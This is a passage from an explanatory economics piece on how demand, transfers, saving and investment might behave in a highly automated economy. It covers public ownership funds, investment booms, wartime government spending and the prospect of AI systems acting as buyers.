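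Transfers would have to be very large if wages nearly vanished. In Imas's first example, owners would have to transfer about 52 percent of output to workers to restore output to 100, roughly double the share that American governments collect in taxes. Higher investment would reduce the transfers needed. Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares in companies, pays everyone a dividend, and doesn't let people sell their stakes. Alaska has a fund like this, but it paid each resident only $1,000 in 2025.

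Giving people more money to spend could also be the wrong remedy. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the country's machines. Software that lasts longer eventually reduces the demand for programmers, so wages fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, as the stock of machines shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Such a country would need more saving, whereas the island needs more spending. Broad ownership of capital could help with both.

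### Output without consumers

Because investment counts toward GDP, an economy could grow explosively for years while people consumed little more than they do now. In the fully automated economy described earlier, 70 cents of capital produces $1 of output a year. Suppose consumption starts at 80 percent of output and grows 3 percent a year, and owners invest the rest. Ignoring construction delays, after five years output would be more than 12 times as large, while consumption would be only 16 percent higher and make up about 7 percent of output.

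Owners might choose this because they expect to consume much more later, fear losing ground to rivals, or like being rich. China came closest to the pattern in the 2000s, when its economy grew by about 10 percent a year while household consumption fell from about 47 to 35 percent of GDP, though consumption still grew quickly in absolute terms. But China could sell to foreign consumers, which the world as a whole can't do.

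Investment is also an unstable source of demand. The BIS reports that the five largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings across 2025 and 2026. Some are borrowing to fund this, and some chip makers and cloud companies have bought stakes in AI laboratories that then committed to buying their products. Investors in canals, railways and the internet also backed real breakthroughs, but they invested more than the returns justified, and recessions followed. If owners of an automated economy lost confidence that anyone would eventually want the output, they could suddenly stop building.

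Governments can buy things that consumers don't want. US federal spending rose from about a tenth of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944. Output grew very quickly during those years, while consumers bought only about a tenth more than before the war. A government that feared a rival's robots could order its own in enormous numbers and pay for them by taxing or borrowing from the owners of AI companies. It wouldn't need to make a profit, as private investors do, but it would need the power to collect the money.

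AI systems could become buyers too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility of a large machine economy when he asked Imas whether services between people could ever be a big part of output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems could own property and choose what to buy, their preferences would help set prices, and they might not care whether a person had done the work. Today the law doesn't let AI systems own anything, so the money an AI agent spends belongs to a person, a company or a government. If the law changed, machines could keep buying chips and electricity after people had everything they wanted.
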